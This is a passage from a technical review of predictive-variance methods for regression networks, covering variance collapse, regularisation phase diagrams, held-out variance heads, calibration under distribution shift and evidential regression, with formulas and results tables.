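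$$\tfrac12\big(1+w(y)\,\lfloor\sigma(x)\rfloor\big)\,r^2$$

where $w(y)$ is larger for rarer targets. A high predicted standard deviation now increases an example's influence on the mean. The method had the lowest errors on rare targets by two of three measures, on two collections of photographs and one of virus proteins. It also includes a second component that rearranges the network's internal features, so the gain may not come from the loss alone, and these measures test only the predicted mean.

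The loss also gives more weight to examples that are merely noisy. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, the predicted standard deviation for a 35-year-old is about 2 years with a clear photograph and 5 years with a blurred one. Weighting by $1/\sigma^2$ would give the clear photograph about six times as much weight as the blurred one. With $w=1$, the new loss gives the blurred photograph twice as much weight as the clear one, although the blurred one contains less information about age.

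## 2023 to 2026: variance collapse in large networks and the return to held-out data

Most of the losses proposed between 2018 and 2023 protect the predicted mean. But a network large enough to fit its training targets exactly can predict a good mean and still predict a bad variance. When the error is 0, the Gaussian NLL of an example is $\ln\sigma$, which is −2.3 at $\sigma=0.1$, −6.9 at $\sigma=0.001$ and −13.8 at $\sigma=10^{-6}$, with no lower limit. If the mean misses a new target by 0.5 at $\sigma=0.001$, the loss on that target is about 125,000, which alone adds 12.5 to the average over 10,000 test points.

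If the predicted mean passes exactly through even one training target, and the variance can change quickly between neighbouring inputs, the variance at that target can shrink towards zero without affecting the other examples. Smoothing the mean doesn't rule this out, because even a smooth curve usually passes through some target or needs only a tiny shift to do so.

### Two penalties and five kinds of solution

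Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied how regularisation changes this behaviour, and extended the analysis in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025). They used one network with weights $\theta$ for the mean and another with weights $\phi$ for the *precision* $\Lambda=1/\sigma^2$, and minimised

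$$\frac{\rho}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\Lambda_i r_i^2-\ln\Lambda_i\big)+(1-\rho)\Big(\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+(1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\Big)$$

The sum is the NLL without its constant. Both $\rho$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. A larger $\rho$ means less regularisation overall, and $\gamma$ is the share of the regularisation applied to the mean network. Dividing the objective by $\rho$ gives the usual penalty strengths, $a_\mu=\gamma(1-\rho)/\rho$ for the mean and $a_\Lambda=(1-\gamma)(1-\rho)/\rho$ for the precision.

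Wong-Toi and colleagues found five kinds of solution, which they arranged in a "phase diagram" with $\rho$ on one axis and $\gamma$ on the other:

| Region | Where it occurs | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both underfit | Small $\rho$ | Constant | Constant |
| Mean underfits | Larger $\rho$, most of the penalty on the mean | Nearly flat | Large where the flat mean misses |
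| Variance overfits | Almost no penalty on the precision | Smooth | Matches each training error separately |
| Mean overfits | $\rho$ near 1, or almost no penalty on the mean | Passes through nearly every target | Close to zero |
| Stable | A narrow band between the others | Follows the main pattern | Follows the noise |

They tried 22 values of each setting, or 484 combinations, with six runs of each. Every network had three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 34,000 weights, and the simulated datasets had only 64 training points. They fitted only the mean for the first half, or nearly half, of training. The same regions appeared in the same order on simulated data and on four UCI datasets, although the boundaries moved. Networks with one or two hidden layers gave a similar diagram on the Concrete data.

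Wong-Toi and colleagues found a sharp boundary between a flat predicted mean and an overfitted one. A slight change in the penalty made the mean's average squared slope jump. The mean's error on test data changed more gradually, which is why a usable range of penalties exists. Near the boundary, some networks could underfit while others overfit, even when they differed only in their starting weights. The members of an ensemble trained there could therefore disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with scarce data.

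### What the proofs establish

To separate these effects from the details of a network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions $\mu(x)$ and $\Lambda(x)$, and the penalties on weights with penalties on the functions' average squared slopes. Physicists call such a description a field theory. At a minimum, small changes to either function must leave the loss unchanged. Without penalties, this gives two conditions at every input:

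$$\Lambda r=0,\qquad r^2=\frac1\Lambda$$

Because $\Lambda$ is positive, the condition on the left holds only if $r=0$. The other condition then becomes $1/\Lambda=0$, which no finite precision satisfies, so the unregularised problem has no finite solution.

Penalizing only the mean or only the precision is not enough to keep the loss bounded below. Suppose the mean equals the observed target everywhere and the precision is a constant $C$. The errors and the slope of the precision are then zero, and the penalty on the mean's slope is a fixed number. The loss is therefore $-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ln C$ plus a constant, so it falls without limit as $C$ grows.

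The same argument works with both penalties, because neither depends on $C$. To prove that a solution exists with two penalties, Wong-Toi and colleagues also had to assume an upper limit on the precision. They describe this limit as a mathematical convenience, but without it their loss has no minimum at any setting. Two penalties are therefore necessary but not sufficient in this theory.

Weight decay protects a real network more than a penalty on slopes does. A network needs larger weights to output a larger constant precision $C$, and the squared weights grow faster than $\ln C$. If the penalty covers all the weights of the precision network, including its output bias, the loss has a lower limit even with no penalty on the mean. A penalty on the mean alone does not give the loss a lower limit, because the mean can still fit one target exactly with a finite penalty, and the precision there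 can grow freely. In their 2023 paper, Wong-Toi and colleagues had concluded only that the precision needs a penalty whatever the penalty on the mean.

The proofs also depend on finite data. With unlimited targets at the same input, the average loss has a finite minimum, where $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error. A real dataset usually has one target per input, so the mean can fit that target's noise, and the minimum disappears.

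### Searching along one line

To avoid trying every pair of penalties, Wong-Toi and colleagues proposed searching only the line $\rho=1-\gamma$, which crossed the stable band in their diagrams. With 22 values of each, this reduces the search from 484 settings to 22. On this line, the penalties are $a_\mu=(1-\rho)^2/\rho$ for the mean and $a_\Lambda=1-\rho$ for the precision. Both are 0.5 at $\rho=0.5$, but at $\rho=0.9$ they are 0.011 and 0.1, so the precision has nine times the penalty of the mean. This is close to the default that Sluijterman and colleagues suggested, ten times as much weight decay on the variance as on the mean. Wong-Toi and colleagues did not derive the boundaries of the stable band, so there is no proof that the line must cross it.

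Wong-Toi and colleagues compared the search with β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$ and with a deep ensemble of six networks trained without penalties. They scaled the UCI targets to a variance of 1. The table shows their results on test data, and lower is better for every measure. The error of the standard deviation is the average squared difference between $\sigma$ and $|r|$, and the calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed probabilities.

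| Dataset | Squared error of the mean: search | β-NLL | Error of the standard deviation: search | β-NLL | Calibration error: search | β-NLL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Power plant | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
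| Solar flux (ClimSim) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The search looks good by the errors of the mean and standard deviation, but some of these results may come from collapsed variances. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the difference between $\sigma$ and $|r|$ is close to $|r|$, so the two errors are nearly equal. Before rounding, they were 0.0350 and 0.0343 on Power plant and 0.0077 and 0.0076 on Yacht. On a simulated sine curve, both were 0.7968. The poor calibration errors on Power plant and Yacht also suggest collapse. One likely cause is that Wong-Toi and colleagues chose the settings by errors on the training data, which are lowest for a network that fits every target and predicts zero variance.

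On Housing, the selected network was calibrated, but its mean was less accurate than always predicting the average, which would give an error of about 1. The ensemble was the best calibrated on three of the five datasets and had the most accurate mean on Power plant (0.018), but its mean was very inaccurate elsewhere, with a squared error of 155 on Housing.

The result on ClimSim, a large collection of climate simulations, is more convincing. The networks used 124 inputs to predict how much direct sunlight reaches the ground, with 10 million training examples and 7,209 test examples. The search beat both other methods on every measure, but each network had only about 164,000 weights, far too few to fit 10 million targets exactly, so the experiment did not test the overparameterised case that the theory describes.

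The one-line search's advantage over β-NLL also shrank between the two papers. On Concrete, β-NLL's squared error was 14.99 in the 2023 paper and 0.55 in the 2025 paper, while the search's error was 0.11 in both. The phase diagram explains well why these networks are difficult to tune, but there is only weak evidence that the one-line search gives reliable uncertainty.

### Variance heads on a frozen network

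Jordahn and colleagues questioned whether regularising the mean is the right remedy. In very large networks, test error can keep falling after the network fits every training target, so a penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit may make the predictions worse. They therefore added no such penalty and learned the variance from data not used to fit the mean, as Nix and Weigend had in phase II.

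1. Train a network on the training data with squared error, then freeze it.
2. Pass each held-out example through the network and record the values $z^l(x)$ of its hidden units at several layers $l$.
3. For each layer, fit a linear variance head by minimising the Gaussian NLL of the held-out errors:

$$\sigma_l^2(x)=\mathrm{softplus}\big(w_l^Tz^l(x)\big)$$

4. Average the resulting predictive distributions with equal weights. For $M$ layers,

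$$p(y\,|\,x)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\mathcal N\big(y;\mu(x),\sigma_l^2(x)\big)$$

All the Gaussians have the same mean, so the variance of the mixture is the average of the $\sigma_l^2$, and its tails are heavier than a single Gaussian's. Averaging also limits the effect of one bad head, because the mixture's density is at least $1/M$ of the best head's density. With five layers, the mixture's NLL on any example is therefore at most $\ln5=1.61$ higher than the best head's.

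Unlike phase II, the method uses several layers and only linear heads, and no joint training follows. Prediction takes a single pass through the network, and the mean does not change.

### Loss of variance information in late layers

The method uses several layers because features trained to predict the mean, especially in the last layer, may lack information about the spread. Nix and Weigend had given the variance its own hidden layer for the same reason.

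Jordahn and colleagues point out that a two-class classifier has some protection against this, because one function determines both the predicted class and the confidence. If that function is smooth, the confidence must pass through 50% on the way from one class to the other. In a mean-variance network, the variance can be arbitrarily small even when the mean is smooth.

The last layers were indeed poor places for a variance head. The table shows the NLL for one property of molecules, $U_0$, with heads fitted on held-out data at five layers of the same kind of network, from earliest to latest:

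| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | One head on all layers | Average of the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.94 | −3.08 | −3.37 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −3.22 | −3.46 |

This result could mean that the last layer had lost the information or that a linear head could not extract it. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by fitting small nonlinear networks to the last layer for 13 prediction targets. With well-chosen weight decay, these networks closed the whole gap to the best linear head on ten targets and part of it on $U_0$, but the gap remained on the other two. The last layer therefore usually still contained the information, but not in a form that a linear head could use.

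Nonlinear heads are harder to fit, though. One that used all the layers had an NLL on $U_0$ between 6.3 and −1.7, depending on the weight decay, and never did nearly as well as the average of linear heads. In AllScAIP, a large transformer model for chemistry, heads at all depths worked about equally well, so late layers are not always worse.

### Results with and without scaling

Jordahn and colleagues compared their method with joint training on four datasets. QM9 contains small molecules with ten calculated properties to predict, split into 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. UTKFace contains photographs for estimating age, and California Housing and Year are tabular datasets. They applied variance scaling to every jointly trained network, using the same held-out data, and also reported results without it. In the table, polarisability, orbital energy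 and $U_0$ (the internal energy at absolute zero) are QM9 properties. All columns show test NLL, so lower is better.

| Target | Joint NLL training, unscaled | Joint NLL training, scaled | β-NLL, scaled | Constant variance, scaled | Heads on frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | 127 | −1.36 | −1.40 | −0.41 | −1.04 |
| Highest occupied orbital energy | 281 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.69 | −1.96 |
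| $U_0$ | 28.5 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.85 | −3.46 |
| UTKFace | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.43 | 3.25 |
| California Housing | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.663 | 0.519 |
| Year | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.36 |

The unscaled results show that variance collapse can be severe. By the formula for the gain from variance scaling, the improvement of 31.4 on $U_0$ means that squared errors were on average about 68 times the predicted variances. For the orbital energy, the factor was about 570. β-NLL did not prevent the collapse, and its unscaled NLL on $U_0$ was 30.1. Scaling by a single factor helped so much because the collapsed variances often still ranked the predictions correctly from most to least certain.

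Scaling made little difference on the two tabular datasets. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training on these datasets once the held-out error of the predicted mean had not improved for 17 passes through the data, and they think training ended before the networks could fit their targets exactly.

Heads fitted to held-out data had the lowest NLL on ten of the 13 targets, though on several of these the lead was only a few hundredths. On California Housing, β-NLL had the lower NLL, 0.434 against 0.519. The held-out head probably did worse on polarisability because its mean came from a network trained on squared error and was then frozen, so it could not improve. That network's average absolute error on polarisability was 0.077, against 0.044 for the network trained on the NLL.

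The largest gains were on $U_0$ and three related properties, where jointly trained networks predicted almost the same variance for every molecule. Held-out errors seem to have mattered more than learned features, since even heads on the features of an untrained network reached −3.12 on $U_0$ at their best setting, better than joint training with scaling. The mixture's heavier tails probably helped too. Jordahn and colleagues did not test a jointly trained network with a Student-t output, which would also have had heavier tails.

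The method's advantage is less clear in coverage. Averaged over the 13 targets, nominal 95% intervals covered 96.8% of test values with the averaged heads, 93.2% with one head on all layers, and 95.8% with joint NLL training and scaling. For nominal 80% intervals, the figures were 88.6%, 81.7% and 89.3%. On the interval score, the single head on all layers ranked best among nine methods, and β-NLL ranked ahead of the averaged heads.

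The amount of held-out data the heads need matters because those examples could otherwise help train the mean. On one QM9 property, the internal energy $U$, the averaged heads fitted on only 200 examples beat the jointly trained networks. But the whole procedure used more than 200 held-out examples, because Jordahn and colleagues had already used all 10,000 held-out molecules to decide when to stop training the mean.

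### Adding uncertainty to a pretrained model

The method is most useful when retraining is impractical. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two models that predict the energies of molecules and were both trained on 100 million molecules from the OMol25 dataset. They fitted the heads on half of a set of 20,000 new molecules, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with two more sets. Once the layer values were stored, fitting took about an hour on an ordinary processor.

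| Variance | UMA: NLL | UMA: calibration error | AllScAIP: NLL | AllScAIP: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.290 | 0.209 | −0.354 | 0.186 |
| One head on all layers | 2.07 | 0.105 | −1.59 | 0.025 |
| Average of heads | −1.36 | 0.133 | −1.94 | 0.053 |

The average of heads had the best NLL on both models, while the single head was better calibrated. The single head's NLL on UMA varied greatly across the three sets, with a standard error of 1.93. The comparison shows that a variance that changes with the input is much better than a constant one, but it does not test whether held-out heads beat joint training at this scale, since nobody trained such a model jointly.

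In these chemistry tasks, the learned variance that Jordahn and colleagues call aleatoric mostly describes the network's own misfit, as in Nix and Weigend's laser series. The targets come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so they contain almost no random noise. "Aleatoric" is a poor name for this variance because more data or a better network could reduce the misfit.

### Optimisation or early stopping?

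Seitzer and colleagues had concluded that joint training on the NLL often leaves the mean stuck at a poor fit. Jordahn and colleagues saw no such failure. NLL training gave a better mean than squared-error training for polarisability, and otherwise its average absolute error was at most about 7% higher and sometimes lower. They suspect that earlier studies used the validation NLL to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose. In a large network, collapsing variances can make the validation NLL rise while the mean is still improving, so this rule would select a mean that was not fully trained.

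That explanation does not fit Seitzer and colleagues' sine curve, where the error of the mean stayed high throughout training. The stuck network also had a high training loss. Where it predicted a flat line, with a standard deviation of about 0.28, the average NLL without its constant was about −0.8, whereas the true mean and variance would give −4.1. Training failed to reach a known better solution, which is the opposite of variance collapse, where the training loss is too low. In another test, where the noise grew with the input, Seitzer and colleagues did show the networks with the best validation NLL, and those had learned the mean well.

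The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Network size.** Seitzer and colleagues tried a range of architectures on the sine curve and found that larger networks tended to do better under the NLL. Jordahn and colleagues used much larger models, including an image network with more than 20 million weights.
- **Data.** The sine curve has one input and very little noise, and the smallest of Seitzer and colleagues' UCI datasets has 308 examples. Jordahn and colleagues' training sets ranged from about 13,000 to 371,000 examples.
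- **Starting weights.** The image network had already learned to classify photographs, so it did not begin with the nearly linear features that Seitzer and colleagues identified as one cause of the failure. The molecular network did start from random weights.
- **Stopping.** Seitzer and colleagues' comparison of architectures on the sine curve used a fixed 200,000 passes through the data. Jordahn and colleagues stopped every method by the held-out error of the mean, after at most 1,000 passes for the molecules, or about 1.1 million updates.

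Jordahn and colleagues' networks succeeded with fewer updates than the stuck network received, so longer training cannot explain their success. The network's size and features seem more likely reasons. Stopping by validation NLL may still have worsened some published results on real data, but it is less likely to explain all of them, because Stirn and colleagues and Sluijterman and colleagues also found very inaccurate means on Naval and Yacht, two datasets with little noise.

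One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train networks of increasing size on Naval, Yacht and a QM9 property, with the NLL and with squared error, from the same random starting weights and for a long fixed time. They could save each network at regular intervals and apply every stopping rule to the same saved networks. If the best mean from NLL training matched the best mean from squared error at every size, and only the networks chosen by validation NLL were worse, the cause would be early stopping. If small networks trained with the NLL had a worse mean at every saved point, along with a high training loss and inflated variances, the cause would be optimisation. If the gap closed as the networks grew, both groups would be right about the networks they had trained.

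## 2019 to 2026: predictions on data unlike the training data

Held-out data can be used to correct the size of a network's predicted variances, but only for inputs like those in the held-out set. For example, a model trained on images from one hospital may predict both the mean and the variance wrongly for images from another. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called a *distribution shift*.

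### The variance output away from the data

The Gaussian NLL is a sum over the training inputs, so two variance functions that agree at those inputs have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Between closely spaced training inputs, the smoothness of the network usually keeps the variance reasonable. Further away, the variance depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the regularisation.

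Most modern networks use ReLU hidden units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough along any straight line through the input space, such a network's output changes at a constant rate. If that output is the natural logarithm of the variance and changes by 1 per unit of distance, the variance grows or shrinks by a factor of about 148 over five units. With tanh units, which Nix and Weigend used, the output levels off at a constant. With either type of unit, the way the predicted variance behaves far from the training data does not depend on how wrong the predicted mean is there.

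*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learns to predict how actions change a simulated robot's state, then plans by simulating many sequences of actions. The plans often lead to states absent from the training data, where the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or became extremely large.

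Their remedy was to limit the log variance $s$ smoothly from above and then from below:

$$s'=s_{\max}-\mathrm{softplus}(s_{\max}-s),\qquad s''=s_{\min}+\mathrm{softplus}(s'-s_{\min})$$

The network learns both limits, and a small penalty keeps them close to the highest and lowest log variances on the training data. With limits of −4 and 0, for example, an output of $s=10$ would give a variance of 1.02 instead of 22,026, and $s=-20$ would give 0.018 instead of $2\times10^{-9}$.

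Chua and colleagues reported that limits on the predicted variance helped significantly. The limits prevent extreme values, but the variance at an unfamiliar state can still fall anywhere between them. The upper limit also comes from errors on the training data, which may be much smaller than errors far from that data.

To represent model uncertainty, Chua and colleagues trained five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. On a simulated two-legged runner, the whole system needed 8 and 125 times fewer samples than two leading methods that do not use a learned model. This result shows that the predictions were useful for planning but does not test their calibration.

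### Why ensemble members disagree, and when they agree and are wrong

Chua and colleagues demonstrated an ensemble of networks on training data with a gap in the inputs. The networks agreed near the data and tended to disagree away from it. A linear model with random starting weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the model predicts a commuter's journey times from a log of her drives. It has a feature for snow, but it never snowed while she kept the log. The feature is zero in every training example, so gradient descent never changes its weight. On the first snowy day, each member of an ensemble of these models adds its own random starting weight to the predicted journey time, so their predictions differ.

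In general, each training step adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors to the weights. Let $\phi_\perp(x)$ be the part of a new input's feature vector that no combination of the training vectors can reproduce. If the starting weights are independent with variance $\tau^2$, and every member fits the training targets exactly, the variance between members at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)=\tau^2\,\lVert\phi_\perp(x)\rVert^2$$

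The disagreement shows that the snowy day is unfamiliar, but the starting weights determine how large the disagreement is. If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes, the members disagree by about 0.1 minutes even if snow adds 20 minutes to the drive.

The members can also agree completely and be wrong. Weight decay would shrink the unused snow weight towards zero, so every member would predict that snow has no effect. The members could also share an error if the log contained snowy drives at five in the morning and clear ones at eight, but no snowy drives at eight. Each feature would be familiar, and every member would add the usual effect of snow to the usual effect of rush hour. If snow causes much longer delays in heavy traffic, they would all underestimate the delay. Deep networks also learn their features, so their predictions can differ in more ways, but the training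 loss doesn't tie the amount of disagreement to the error.

### Coverage before and after a shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on classification tasks with shifted data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* reports that they found ensembles less overconfident than other methods on such data. The lesson for regression is to test calibration after a shift as well as before it. The sizes of the effects do not carry over, because a classifier can be no less confident than giving every class equal probability, whereas a regression network's variance has no such limit.

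Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested regression on images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each training set had 6,592 to 20,614 images, and every method used the same type of network. They compared five ways of making 90% intervals:

- a squared-error network with conformal intervals of fixed width
- five squared-error networks, with a variance that comes only from their disagreement
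- one mean-variance network
- a deep ensemble of five mean-variance networks
- quantile regression, in which a network outputs the two ends of the interval directly

They then widened or narrowed every interval by a constant so that exactly 90% of the targets in a validation set fell inside. The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so if the share on the test images is far from 90%, the shift is the cause.

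Two of the tasks used synthetic images, for counting cells and measuring the angle of a chair. Gustafsson and colleagues made shifted versions by leaving either the middle or both ends of the target range out of training. The other tasks used real images. For heart volume, for example, they trained on hearts at the end of a contraction and tested on hearts just before one, when the volume is larger. The table shows the share of test targets inside the intervals:

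| Test data | Conformal, fixed width | Squared-error ensemble | Mean-variance network | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no shift | 91.2% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| Cell counts, ends left out | 55.4% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Cell counts, middle left out | 64.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 64.5% |
| Chair angles, no shift | 90.5% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
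| Chair angles, ends left out | 61.6% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 66.1% |
| Chair angles, middle left out | 66.0% | 75.0% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87.1% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Heart volume, larger volumes | 60.3% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 71.1% |
| Brain tumour size, new scans | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Skin lesion size, Australia instead of Austria | 70.8% | 74.2% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 72.0% |
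| Area of cell nuclei, different source of slides | 84.1% | 81.3% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 68.4% |
| Area of buildings, rural Austria instead of US cities | 63.8% | 77.2% | 69.9% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

Every method's coverage was close to 90% without a distribution shift, but under a shift every method was overconfident on every dataset. The shift was mildest for the brain scans, because Gustafsson and colleagues split them at random and only ensured that test images came from different scans than the training images. Conformal intervals were also overconfident, because their guarantee requires exchangeability, which the shifts violated. Coverage fell each time Gustafsson and colleagues increased the synthetic shifts.

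These averages include targets inside the training range, so they understate the failure on targets outside it. In the chair test with the ends left out, about two thirds of the test angles were inside the training range. If the deep ensemble still covered 90% of those, it covered only about 5% of the rest. Under the same assumption, it covered about 27% of the cell counts outside the training range, which were half of the counts.

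On the slides of cell nuclei, learning a variance made the intervals less reliable. The mean-variance network's intervals covered far fewer of the test targets than the fixed-width ones, even though they were wider on average on the validation images (1,212 pixels against 994). Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this. Variances that were too small on the unfamiliar slides would produce this pattern, though a less accurate mean might also contribute.

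### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Wrong intervals do less harm if the model can refuse to answer when an input is unfamiliar. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this by rejecting images with a high predicted variance, with high disagreement between ensemble members, or with unusual features. For the last filter, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the hidden features of the training images and rejected images whose features had a low density. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the validation images. The table gives the share of test images accepted, followed by the coverage for those images:

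| Model and filter | Cell counts, middle left out | Chair angles, middle left out | Heart volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network, no filter | 100%, 66.0% | 100%, 69.4% | 100%, 73.1% |
| Filter by predicted variance | 97.5%, 65.3% | 98.1%, 69.0% | 69.2%, 74.8% |
| Filter by features | 49.4%, 89.1% | 64.9%, 91.2% | 70.8%, 75.2% |
| Deep ensemble, no filter | 100%, 70.7% | 100%, 73.1% | 100%, 79.6% |
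| Filter by disagreement | 91.5%, 68.3% | 77.1%, 79.5% | 68.6%, 76.3% |
| Filter by features | 49.3%, 89.7% | 64.9%, 90.5% | 64.7%, 79.8% |

In the cell-counting test, about half of the test images had counts that never occurred in training, but the variance filter accepted 97.5% of all test images, a larger share than it accepted of the familiar validation images. The ensemble members also mostly agreed on the test images, even though many of their predictions were wrong. The feature filter rejected about half of the images and brought coverage back to almost 90%, so the hidden layers did contain information about which images were unfamiliar.

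On heart volumes, none of the filters helped much. Rejecting the images with the most disagreement lowered the ensemble's coverage from 79.6% to 76.3%. That works out to about 87% coverage on the rejected images, presumably because disagreement had widened their intervals. The feature filter worked almost perfectly on synthetic images but gave only small improvements on most of the real datasets. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better models of which inputs are familiar.

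Many of these shifts change which targets occur. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead shifts the inputs of ordinary tabular datasets. It divides each of Boston housing, Concrete and Wine into two clusters by their inputs, then trains mostly on the more spread-out cluster and tests mostly on the other. This is a harder test than the usual random split, where almost every test example resembles some training examples.

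Molecular benchmarks often don't test predictions on molecules unlike the training data. For the energy gap between two molecular orbitals in QM9, Jordahn and colleagues found nearly equal average errors with all six training methods (42.8 to 43.6), while the NLL ranged from −1.29 with constant variance to −1.48 with variance heads fitted on held-out data. The differences in NLL therefore come mainly from the variances. But the training and test molecules belong to the same collection, so the result does not show how reliable the variances would be for a new class of molecules.

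### Can one larger network replace an ensemble?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* challenged the idea that disagreement between members gives ensembles a special advantage on data unlike the training data. It split the uncertainty of image-classifier ensembles into the members' average uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Disagreement was higher on images unlike the training data, but among images with the same average uncertainty, it was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Disagreement therefore added little to what the average uncertainty already showed about whether an image was unfamiliar.

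The study also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of predicted probabilities, were almost equal on ordinary test images (0.084) and on newly collected ones (0.210). Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. Across many architectures, ensembles and single networks with equal accuracy on ordinary images had almost equal accuracy on shifted images.

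According to its discussion section, the study covers only networks with enough capacity to fit their training data exactly, and training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

The result may not carry over to regression either, where a mean-variance network has a separate output for its uncertainty. In the chair test with the middle left out, filtering by predicted variance accepted 98.1% of the images and did not improve coverage. Filtering by disagreement accepted 77.1% and raised coverage from 73.1% to 79.5%. Disagreement therefore contained information that a single network's variance lacked, but filtering by it did not help in the corresponding test on cell counts.

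Averaged over Gustafsson and colleagues' ten shifted datasets, coverage was 70.6% for one mean-variance network and 73.6% for the deep ensemble. The gain is small compared with the remaining gap to 90%. A larger single network might have achieved the same gain, but Gustafsson and colleagues used the same size of network throughout, so their results cannot show whether it would for regression.

### Evidential regression

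Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, tried to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass through one network. Their network outputs a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target:

$$y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N\big(\gamma,\sigma^2/\nu\big),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. The network has four outputs for each target. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

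$$\text{noise variance}=\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{model variance}=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

In Bayesian statistics, $\nu$ acts like the number of earlier observations used to estimate the mean, so a large $\nu$ from a network is meant to indicate a lot of evidence for its prediction.

Averaging over all values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution for the target. With $\Omega=2\beta(1+\nu)$, its NLL is

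$$\mathrm{NLL}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu}-\alpha\ln\Omega+\big(\alpha+\tfrac12\big)\ln\big(\nu(y-\gamma)^2+\Omega\big)+\ln\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\tfrac12)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Amini and colleagues added a penalty for claiming evidence where the prediction is wrong:

$$L=\mathrm{NLL}+\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The user chooses $\lambda$. Amini and colleagues found that setting $\lambda$ to zero made the network overconfident and a high value made its uncertainty too large.

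The method had a lower NLL than the published deep-ensemble results on seven of nine UCI datasets, and it made predictions in about a quarter to a third of the time. Its heavier tails may partly explain the lower NLL. Amini and colleagues also trained a network to estimate distances in indoor photographs. On new indoor scenes, its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its predicted uncertainty rose on photographs of outdoor driving about as clearly as the other methods' did. That shows the method could detect a very large shift, but not that the size of the uncertainty matched the errors.

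### Why the data cannot separate the two variances

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the training loss does not determine the model uncertainty. Write $c=\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so that $\Omega=2c\nu$. Substituting this into the NLL cancels every $\nu$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\big(\alpha+\tfrac12\big)\ln\big((y-\gamma)^2+2c\big)-\alpha\ln(2c)+\text{terms in }\alpha\text{ only}$$

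The network can therefore change $\nu$ freely and adjust $\beta$ to keep $c$ the same, without changing the predictive distribution. With $\alpha=2$ and $c=18$, for instance, all of these outputs fit any dataset equally well:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Noise variance | Model variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 16.4 | 18 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 18 |

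A good NLL on the UCI datasets is evidence only for the total variance. The penalty does not resolve the ambiguity correctly, because it always falls as $\nu$ decreases and reaches its minimum at $\nu=0$, where all the variance counts as model uncertainty. This happens even with unlimited data, when model uncertainty should disappear.

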